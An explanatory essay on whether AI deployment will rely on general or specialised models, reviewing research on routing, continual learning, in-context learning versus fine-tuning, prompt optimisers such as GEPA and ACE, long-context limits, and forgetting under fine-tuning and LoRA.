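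In 2025, Laurie Voss had predicted a year of fine-tuned small models. After the announcement, Voss, by then head of developer relations at Arize, argued instead in *The end of fine-tuning* that the industry had split, with about 1% of companies training more than ever and the other 99% improving their prompts, tools and tests. The percentages come from a remark on social media, not a count. The article's main example of the 1% is the coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and can feed their responses to a new version back into training within two hours. After one round of this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher.

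A law firm that reviews a few hundred contracts a month could not copy this method, because it would collect too little feedback. If most companies are in the law firm's position, most applications will use general models, though specialised models could still handle a large share of requests because of a few companies like Cursor. Companies that train specialised models also work on context. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, built its SWE-1.5 model by repeatedly adjusting the tools and prompts around it and then retraining the model to suit them.

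## Two views in between: mixed systems, and general models that keep learning

A company can use a general model to plan each job and handle unusual cases, and cheaper specialised models to do the routine work. Thomson Reuters already runs a mixture of this kind. Some people instead expect general models to specialise after deployment, by updating their own weights as they learn a job. They think neither prompts nor a single round of fine-tuning can give a model a new employee's ability to improve with practice.

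### Dividing the work

Developers now sell models for the routine part of this arrangement. In November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember for repetitive agent work, such as calling tools and extracting data. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* says it does the routine work while a bigger model plans. A month earlier, Microsoft and Cloudflare had launched models that pick from fixed options instead of writing text. Microsoft says its model cost 200 times less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in one internal test, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*.

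Muse Ember is a small general model, so a company can build a mixed system without fine-tuning anything.

### How a request reaches a model

The system must decide which model gets each request. A router decides before any model answers. A cascade sends every request to the cheap model first, then passes it to the expensive one if the first model's answer looks doubtful.

*SWE-Router* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, sets out the router's decision as a comparison. The router estimates each model's chance of success on the request, *r*, and its cost, *c*. A number λ converts dollars into chances of success. The router picks the cheap model when

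$$r_{\text{cheap}} - \lambda c_{\text{cheap}} > r_{\text{strong}} - \lambda c_{\text{strong}}$$

Suppose a law firm's small model reviews a clause for 1 cent and is right 90% of the time, while a frontier model costs 20 cents and is right 98% of the time. If a correct review is worth $1 to the firm, λ is 1 and the small model scores higher, 0.89 to 0.78. If a correct review is worth $10, λ is 0.1 and the frontier model scores higher, 0.96 to about 0.90. The choice therefore depends on how much a mistake costs the firm, as well as on each model's accuracy and price.

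The estimates can be wrong because the difficulty of a request is often unclear at the start. *SWE-Router* notes that a software agent may learn this only after a few steps, once it has seen the files and error messages. A liability clause can look standard until the model reaches a definition forty pages later.

A cascade has more information to use, since it can examine the small model's answer. One common test uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model was confident, so the system returns the answer; if entropy is high, it sends the request to the larger model. But small models can be confidently wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found the same near-zero average entropy for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them.

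The system can instead ask the cheap model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning, but five answers cost about five times as much as one. Escalating may not help anyway. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a set of factual questions that the larger model also lacked the knowledge to answer. In such cases, retrieval would probably help more than a bigger model.

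Reducing how often a router picks too simple a method tends to increase how often it picks one that is too elaborate. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) measured this in a system that chooses between simple and elaborate ways for models to work together. A rule based on each problem's difficulty tier chose too simple a method on 27.4% of problems and too elaborate a method on 12.5%. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made the choice, those figures became 18.0% and 33.3%. The system then solved 73.8% of the problems instead of 65.0%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

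### The cost of a finished task

*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) criticises earlier routers for counting only the price of a single call, because agents often fail and try again. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a finished task costs *c/p* on average. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs 10 cents per finished task, while one that costs 6 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs less than 7 cents.

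This formula favours the cheap model because it assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success and that the system notices every failure at no cost. In practice, a model may fail at the same task every time, and an unnoticed mistake can cost far more than the tokens. A cascade saves money only if the cheap attempts and the checks together cost less than the expensive calls they avoid.

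In *RSI-Router*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted all the calls needed to run whole tasks. Their system divides each task between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Before each step, the small model reads the previous three steps and names the next subtask, such as finding the relevant code or checking a fix. The router looks up which model handles that subtask and adds instructions for it to that model's prompt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had chosen the assignments and written the instructions by studying runs on separate training tasks. It tried four ways of dividing the work in each of six rounds.

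The mixture scored higher than DeepSeek alone on all five benchmarks and cost 51.7% less on average. The savings were 75% to 82% on simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, but only 18.0% on computer terminal tasks and 8.1% on software repair. The small model could finish only 5% of the terminal tasks by itself, so it was useful there mainly for doing parts of tasks it could not finish alone. Several older routers, which give each whole task to one model, sent every task to DeepSeek on some benchmarks.

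These results probably overstate the benefit of routing. The costs leave out Codex's six rounds of preparation. When DeepSeek ran alone, it did not have the written instructions, which might have raised its scores too. For each benchmark, Li and colleagues report the cheapest version that matched DeepSeek on the test tasks, but a company could not know in advance which version that would be. The gain in software repair is one extra success in 96 runs.

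Li and colleagues did not fine-tune either model. They adapted the system only through routing and written instructions, so their study is evidence for mixed systems but not for specialised weights. Under this view, the number of distinct sets of weights could be large or small. If ten thousand companies each trained five models for their busiest tasks, there would be 50,000 specialised models, even if a few general models still did the planning. If companies instead gave the same work to shared models like Muse Ember, a mixed system would need only two or three sets of weights, and thousands of companies could use the same ones.

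### General models that learn a job

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Patel (2025), in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called the lack of it a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. He rated the models "5/10" at these tasks and had no way to help them improve as his human editors had.

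Patel compared prompting to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the teacher writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, nobody will play well on a first attempt. Language models do learn during a session, and their suggestions improve after Patel has rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but they lose this understanding when the session ends. He did not think fine-tuning solved the problem, because his editors had improved by noticing small things, without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their work. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

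The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that fine-tuning differs from human learning only in degree. People also notice when something has gone well and adjust. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that users lacked an easy way to do it. If so, Patel's complaint is partly an argument for many specialised models, one for each user's taste.

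Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wants models to learn in deployment. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that pre-training had led people to think of a general intelligence as a system that can do everything from the start. People themselves, he said, lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and would specialise on the job, as a programmer or a doctor for example. Sutskever also said that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. It would have to avoid forgetting what it had already learned, and researchers have several training methods that limit forgetting.

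### Written memory instead of new weights

The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* describes how a model might learn a job by keeping good notes, without any change to its weights. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as which language the company prefers, and a detailed record of what it did and learned. It keeps the memories in its context window for every later task and opens the records from disk when it needs them.

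The essay estimates how long the space would last. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens remain for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens, would fill that in 50 days. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last over a year. By then a newer model would probably have replaced the model, and could inherit its notes and compress them. A user with personally trained weights would have to train again. The essay also proposes training models to write better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them, but its author had not tested this.

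Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it into its context. Amodei called learning in context a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job, but noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought that learning in context and ordinary training might together be enough for most of AI's economic value.

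Patel answered that code is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is already written down. Even there, he had seen Claude Code undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he added that a store of context keeps growing as a model learns from more users, whereas training compresses experience in a way that helps the model generalise.

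Patel is persuasive about skills that people can't put into words, such as those of Bridgewater's investors. But his saxophone students only get notes about other people's attempts. A model's memory can also hold the attempts themselves, with the corrections, which is closer to what improved its suggestions during Patel's sessions. For preferences, procedures and the history of a project, written memory looks more practical, because staff can read and correct it. On this view, the number of sets of weights stays small, because even a million users with different memories could share one model.

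### What developers have said and shipped

At the start of 2026, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In February, Amodei said there was a good chance it would be solved within one or two years. Patel had written on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that in 2026 developers would probably release something they called continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In August 2026, he was still writing about continual learning as a future development.

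The memory that developers have put into products consists of text. Pathways AI describes continual learning in 2026 as "entirely explicit", with software selecting text files and adding them to the model's context. It criticises Claude's memory for often bringing up irrelevant details, such as a user's job search in an answer about fruit flies.

Some companies sell repeated retraining under a similar name. Datawizz (2026) announced Continuous Learning, a product that collects evidence such as staff corrections and reopened support tickets, trains a specialised model on it, and tests the result before release. The company says "continuous" is a setting and the training is not always on. Cursor's rapid retraining of its autocomplete model is closer to Patel's idea, but Cursor improves one model at one task for all its users, while Patel wants a model that learns what a particular employer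 likes.

Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes a November experiment in which Jiajun Fan's team let an open-weight model of 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The model examined the mathematics problems it had failed, often because it had run out of tokens before finishing. It found an internal pattern associated with those failures and weakened it, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to regard the paper as a major turning point. However, the model repaired a general fault, which is a different problem from learning the habits of a workplace over six months.

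### One shared learner or many separate ones

If continual learning arrives, it could produce one set of weights or millions. Copies of a model doing different jobs might pool what they learn, so that one general model gradually becomes good at all of them, or what each company's copy learns might stay separate. O'Neill and Partridge, in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, argue for separate models because remembering becomes more demanding as a model has to remember a wider range of things. Their employer, Baseten, hosts custom models. Companies would also have reason to object to pooling if their competitors used the same model.

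In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel counts fewer than five prominent "AI minds" today, all similar because they trained on much the same data. He predicts more variety as models learn from different experience, but he also expects developers to find ways to merge the lessons from separate copies back into the main model.

Separate weights are expensive to serve, which would limit how far they could spread. A chip works efficiently when it uses the same weights to answer many requests at once. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 answers in progress at once to make full use of the hardware. A large company might generate that much traffic, but one person with a private copy could use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. Adapters would avoid much of this expense, but only if they can hold what the model needs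 to learn. If they can't, large companies may get models that learn from them alone, while individuals share a general model and keep their personal history in text.

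## What a model can learn from its context, and what needs training

Whether text can replace training depends on what a model can learn from its context. Experiments so far suggest that models use new facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they are trained on them. But when there are a hundred or more examples of an unfamiliar task, models usually learn more from training. Software that writes and revises prompts has made context more effective, but models still struggle to learn patterns from very long inputs.

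### How a prompt can teach without changing the weights

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, learns from its prompt through attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers. Roughly, the query represents the information that would help at this point, the key represents the kind of information the token offers, and the value represents the information itself. The network compares the current token's query, $q$, with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, then adds up the values $v_i$ in proportion to how well they match:

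$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The proportions $a_i$ depend on both these weights and the text, so the model carries out a different calculation for each prompt even though its weights stay the same.

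Suppose the contract firm's prompt contains ten clauses, each followed by the colour a lawyer gave it. When the model reaches an eleventh clause, attention can pick out the most similar earlier clauses and carry their colours forward. A large model repeats this through dozens of layers, so it can also combine the results into something like a rule.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The training software measures the error $L$ in the model's prediction of the approved answer, works out how each weight affected it, and moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces it:

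$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

After fine-tuning, the model no longer has the training examples in its context and must rely on its changed weights. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and learning from a prompt to an open-book one.

Some researchers have shown that attention can imitate the gradient steps of fine-tuning in a single pass through the network, which might suggest that a model learns the same things from a prompt as from fine-tuning. Others have found that learning from a prompt varies with the model's size and the diversity of its training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared which test items were easy under each method. These were largely the same after a few examples but diverged as the model learned more under both methods.

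### The same facts, read or trained in

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They then asked it questions that required using the facts in a new form.

One set of facts described fictional celebrities. A training sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the model would then have to pick the film's director from four names. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, and the fine-tuned model chose those names whatever the question. It had learned which names tend to follow a description, but not how to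 get from the film back to Barrington.

Models also did much better on simple logic problems with the premises in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, though fine-tuning still beat chance. For example, a model told that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon should conclude that all troff are yomp.

The gap narrowed when the facts were related to one another. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the key terms. The fine-tuned model could now reverse some facts, perhaps because related facts in other articles supported the same answer. Neither method worked well when the model had only one fact about a category.

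To address this, the researchers had a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, including rephrasings, reversals and links between documents. They then fine-tuned on the original facts plus these inferences. The resulting model did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on many of the others. The contract firm could likewise train on both the statement that its standard cap is twelve months' fees and the inference that a supplier's offer of six months is below that standard.

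Fine-tuning on facts is therefore less limited than the celebrity test suggests, provided someone first works out what the facts imply. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and mostly used nonsense words. They also found that too much text in the prompt interfered with learning from it, so for the largest datasets they included only an eighth of the documents.

### When more examples favour training

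Companies more often want to teach a model a task than a set of facts. Testing how well a model learns a task is hard to do fairly, because the model may have seen the task during pre-training. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing six formal languages, each with a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are valid. They gave 18 open-weight models between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. A model passed if it assigned valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single edit that broke the grammar.

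The score was the chance that a model would rank a random valid string above a random broken one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. After fine-tuning on enough strings, typically about 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning also scored higher for most models when both methods had the same number of strings, and the gap widened as the number rose. For three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting scored nearly as high.

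The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the grammar after the model had learned it. Both methods then did well only on the language closest to the original. Rare tokens also hurt prompting more than fine-tuning, which could matter to a company with its own codes and abbreviations. However, the models had at most 13 billion weights and received no instructions, so the study leaves out much of what makes prompting useful in practice.

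Bornschein and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 23 reasoning tasks. The results for the smallest and largest Gemma-2 models show where training begins to pay (average accuracy, in per cent):

| Method | 2B model, 30 examples | 2B model, about 150 | 27B model, 30 examples | 27B model, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37.2 | 37.6 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
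| Both | 55.3 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

For the large model, prompting was slightly ahead of fine-tuning at 30 examples but well behind at 150, because adding examples to the prompt barely helped. Using a stronger general model made up for much of this gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.6% with prompting alone, which was better than the fine-tuned 27-billion-weight Gemma but worse than Gemma with both fine-tuning and prompting.

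The gain also depended on how much the base model had already learned. In one artificial task, the model reads 20 binary digits and must output after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Gemma got under 2% of the sequences right with 300 examples in its prompt, but all of them after fine-tuning on about 100 examples. For translation from English into Kurdish, fine-tuning improved very little on what examples in the prompt achieved, and for translation into English it made results slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models were using skills from pre-training, which a few hundred sentences could not improve much.

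One risk of combining the methods is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its prompt, even when the training prompts contain examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Contrast Matters*, which tested four open-weight models on translation, database queries and similar tasks. When the examples in the training prompts were chosen at random, as in Bornschein's study, the model learned to ignore them. It then gained little from a very similar example in its prompt and did worse than a model fine-tuned without examples. When the training prompts contained only similar examples, the model did worse on unusual inputs and became more prone to copying answers blindly. Mixing similar and random examples largely fixed both problems.

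This could be a serious fault for the contract firm. A lawyer might add last week's ruling on a clause to the prompt, and the fine-tuned model might still apply the old rule. The firm should test for this before relying on a specialised model with a playbook that changes.

### Software that improves the prompt

The comparisons so far used examples with few or no instructions, so they understate what a good prompt can do. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a program that writes better instructions by trial and error. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the one the user wrote. One round for the contract firm would go like this:

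1. GEPA chooses a prompt from the pool. It favours those that score best on the most validation examples, a set of clauses kept aside for comparing prompts. A prompt that is mediocre overall but best on indemnity clauses can therefore survive.
2. The model reviews a few training clauses with this prompt, and the software records its reasoning and answers.
3. A scoring program marks each review and explains the mark in words, for example "missed that the cap excludes data breaches".
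4. A language model reads the prompt, the recorded reasoning and the comments. It works out what in the instructions caused the mistakes and rewrites them.
5. The original model reviews the same clauses with the new prompt. If its score improves, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and tests it on all the validation examples.

GEPA repeats this until its budget of attempts runs out, then returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, GEPA started from a one-line instruction to write the second search query. The final prompt told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first search found a parish's population but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

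Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on six tasks using the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA had between about 1,800 and 7,100. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA's largest lead was on HotpotQA, the two-search task, where it scored 62.3 to GRPO's 43.3. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 38 to 32.

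GEPA's lead over GRPO is impressive, but it doesn't show that prompts generally beat training. GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point and slightly lowered the score on another task, so on those tasks GEPA was compared with training that had taught the model almost nothing. GEPA also had written comments to learn from, while GRPO had only a numerical score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests that such differences in feedback may explain part of GEPA's lead, and cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which GRPO did better on some tasks.

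Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also improved another model, raising the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0. With prompts GEPA wrote specifically for GPT-4.1 Mini, the average was 65.2. This supports the argument that context is easier than weights to transfer to a new model.

### GEPA in other hands

Later users have had mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA with two newer open-weight models. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek improved mainly because more of its answers were complete and in a format the scoring software could read. GEPA helped neither model on HotpotQA, but in this version the models were given ten paragraphs that contained the answer and did not have to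 search, so there was less to learn than in the original study.

Giummarra and colleagues also warn that prompt optimisers can be fooled by luck. If a program tries $k$ prompts on $n$ validation examples and keeps the best, the winner will usually look better than the original even when none of them is. The expected false gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the difference between the two prompts' scores varies from one example to the next. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts and 100 examples, this came to 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and on new questions it did no better than the original. The contract firm would need to keep some contracts out of the whole process to find out whether its new prompt really works.

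GEPA needs enough model calls too. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the original prompt when limited to 250 model calls. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did. More attempts don't always help. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents had, but found no improvement after about 8,000 scored answers.

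GEPA also helps little when the first prompt is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve a carefully written prompt for a model that checks another model's tool calls. The new prompt was four and a half times as long and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another. GEPA seems to work best when the starting prompt lacks one of the task's rules and the feedback helps reveal it.

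### A playbook that grows

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time, which can discard useful detail. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which an earlier method had a model rewrite its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than with no notes. Patel had a similar problem when Claude Code's summary left out the reason for a change.

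The ACE method keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with a record of how often it has helped or misled the model. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second works out what went right or wrong, and a third proposes new entries. Ordinary software then adds these to the playbook and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated email and other apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. On two financial tests, ACE raised the average from 69.1 to 81.9, while GEPA reached 72.5. All the methods they compared worked through context, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning on the same examples would have done better.

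ACE depends on reliable feedback. It worked nearly as well on AppWorld without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. Labelling financial data gives no such signal, and when ACE had to learn that task as it went along, without the answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Contract review is more like the financial task, because a bad redline produces no error message. The firm's lawyers would have to correct the model's work for the playbook to improve, much as they would have to provide examples for fine-tuning.

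Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models benefit from long, detailed ones. Both can be right, because a task like HotpotQA may need only brief instructions, as Zhang and colleagues accept, whereas an agent using dozens of unfamiliar tools has more to remember. But a playbook cannot grow forever. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE for use in Vietnamese education, identifies two weak points: the choice of which entries to show the model and the way the model writes new ones.

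### Where long contexts fail

If a firm's archive doesn't fit in the context window, the firm must retrieve parts of it or compress it into a trained memory. Even when the text fits, the model may not use it well.

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They distinguished finding a fact in the text, tracking something as it changes, and learning a pattern from many observations. For the contract firm, these might mean finding the liability cap, working out the current terms after thirty amendments, and using a particular partner's past decisions to predict what she would accept.

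With 512,000 tokens of context, the frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, found facts almost perfectly but were much worse at tracking changes. They often did no better than simple guessing strategies when following balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles, or orders in a simulated market. The models were told not to use code, which would make some of these tasks easy, so an agent that can run programs should do better, at least where it can turn the changes into data.

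Learning patterns from long inputs was also hard. The tasks included predicting a chess player's next move from their past games and ranking papers by one reviewer's preferences. Accuracy tended to fall as the inputs grew longer, even though more observations should make such tasks easier. Models trained to reason at length often did worse than their base models, because they ran out of tokens or oversimplified the task. If post-training is part of the cause, developers may be able to fix this in later general models.

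What a context window contains may matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open-weight models on finding a statement in a long text. When filler surrounded the statement, four models stayed at 97% accuracy or better, one of them even at 32,000 tokens. When statements of the same form replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. A law firm's archive resembles the harder test because it is full of nearly identical clauses. The models had at most 3 billion weights, and larger ones probably cope better. Still, the finding is a reason to choose a few relevant precedents instead of loading the whole archive.

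The wording of a request can also affect accuracy. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find a short run of words that met certain conditions in about 128,000 tokens of text. Most became much less accurate when asked for every such run, even though there was still only one, but Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate. A lawyer who asks for all the unusual clauses in a contract may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks for an example.

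An agent's context needs less clutter, but simply cutting it is risky because the agent also needs a record of what it has already done. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents failed more often on tasks with more interdependent steps. Shortening the record of earlier steps made the decline steeper, while padding it with extra text did not.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Bridgewater's investors could recognise an important story more easily than they could explain why it mattered. A prompt can convey such a skill through examples, and a program like GEPA can try to turn the examples into instructions. The LEAPS results suggest that a long list of past decisions may not be enough. However, Yen and colleagues did not fine-tune models on the same observations, so their study does not show that training would have succeeded. The evidence that models learn unfamiliar patterns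 better through training than from context comes mainly from smaller models and artificial tasks, though Bridgewater's result suggests the same for real work.

Developers at the software company C3 AI use a proprietary system for describing data, which does not appear in public training data. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports C3 AI's own figures for an internal coding test. With retrieval alone, the pass rate was 11%. Frontier models working as agents with tools reached about 60%, but took roughly two minutes per response. C3 AI now trains its own model, Narwhal, for this work.

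Lorica concludes that the models had the information but had not learned how C3 AI's system worked. That fits the 11%, since finding a page of documentation is much easier than writing correct code from it. But the rise to 60% required no change to any model's weights, so much of the early failure came from giving the models documents without a way to try things out. The remaining failures and the two-minute wait are reasons to consider training. To find out how much training adds, C3 AI would have to run Narwhal and an untuned frontier model on the same test, with the same tools and time.

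## Training a model further without losing what it could do

Training can teach a model patterns that it fails to pick up from its context, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes how the company trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on internal documents to build an assistant for its staff. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from 85% to 45%.

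Researchers now have several ways to limit this forgetting. They work fairly well when a model of modest size learns one new task, but much less well when it goes through a long series of updates.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A model uses the same weights to grade a clause, write an email and follow an instruction, so changing them to improve one task can affect all the others.

Each fine-tuning step, of size $\eta$, reduces the error on the new data, $L_{\text{new}}$. Its effect on the error for an old task, $L_{\text{old}}$, is roughly

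$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the same change in the weights would reduce both errors, the product of the two gradients is positive and the old task improves too. If the tasks need opposite changes, the product is negative and the old error grows. Ordinary fine-tuning never measures $L_{\text{old}}$, so nothing in the procedure corrects this increase.

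Training can even make a model worse at the task it is meant to learn. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. The training examples were medical questions with answers but no reasoning. After training, the model's responses were 29% shorter, and its accuracy on medical questions had fallen from 31.2% to 23.5%. It had learned to answer briefly, like the examples, and lost some of the reasoning it needed.

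Further training can cause this kind of harm even when every training example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier whose training examples carry a style as well as a right answer. Fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, disrupting predictions that used to be correct. The analysis covers a model that outputs a single token, so it offers an intuition about large language models rather than a proof.

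How much forgetting matters depends on the job. The contract firm can accept a clause grader that can no longer write poetry, but not one that stops following instructions or using the playbook in its prompt.

### Mixing in old data

One remedy, called replay, is to mix examples of the old abilities into the new training data, so that training reduces the error on both. Thinking Machines did not have Qwen3-8B's original training data, so it had the model answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed those answers with its documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved Qwen3-8B's chat abilities less well than its own answers did.

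With 30% chat data in the training mix, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions but learned less about the documents. No mixture preserved the original IFEval score, and even training on chat data alone lowered it, which is surprising because the model had written those answers itself. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. A training step toward one batch changes the model a little, and the remaining answers then no longer match what it would write.

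Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) also object to replay in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, because a model has to rehearse more and more material as it gains experience. This is a serious problem for a model that learns every day, but a small one for a law firm that trains a clause grader once a year.

### Adapters and the mathematics of LoRA

LoRA limits the change to the weights instead of changing the data. A large model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

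$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin $A$ and $B$ are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ is 16 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 16, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$.

$A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers from the previous layer to 16, and $B$ turns those 16 into 4,096 small corrections to the output. The corrections can therefore vary in only 16 independent ways, whatever the training data. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model at the start of training.

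LoRA also saves computation. For a square matrix of width $N$, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts $3N^2$ multiplications per token in full fine-tuning and $2N^2 + 6Nr$ with LoRA. For the matrix above, full fine-tuning takes about 50.3 million multiplications per token and LoRA takes about 33.9 million.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) provided early evidence that models trained with LoRA adapters learn less than fully trained models but also forget less. After continued pre-training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully trained model scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities, while a model with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, however, a model with an adapter of the same rank forgot nearly as much as a fully trained one. The mathematical text, which was mostly English sentences, caused the least forgetting with either method.

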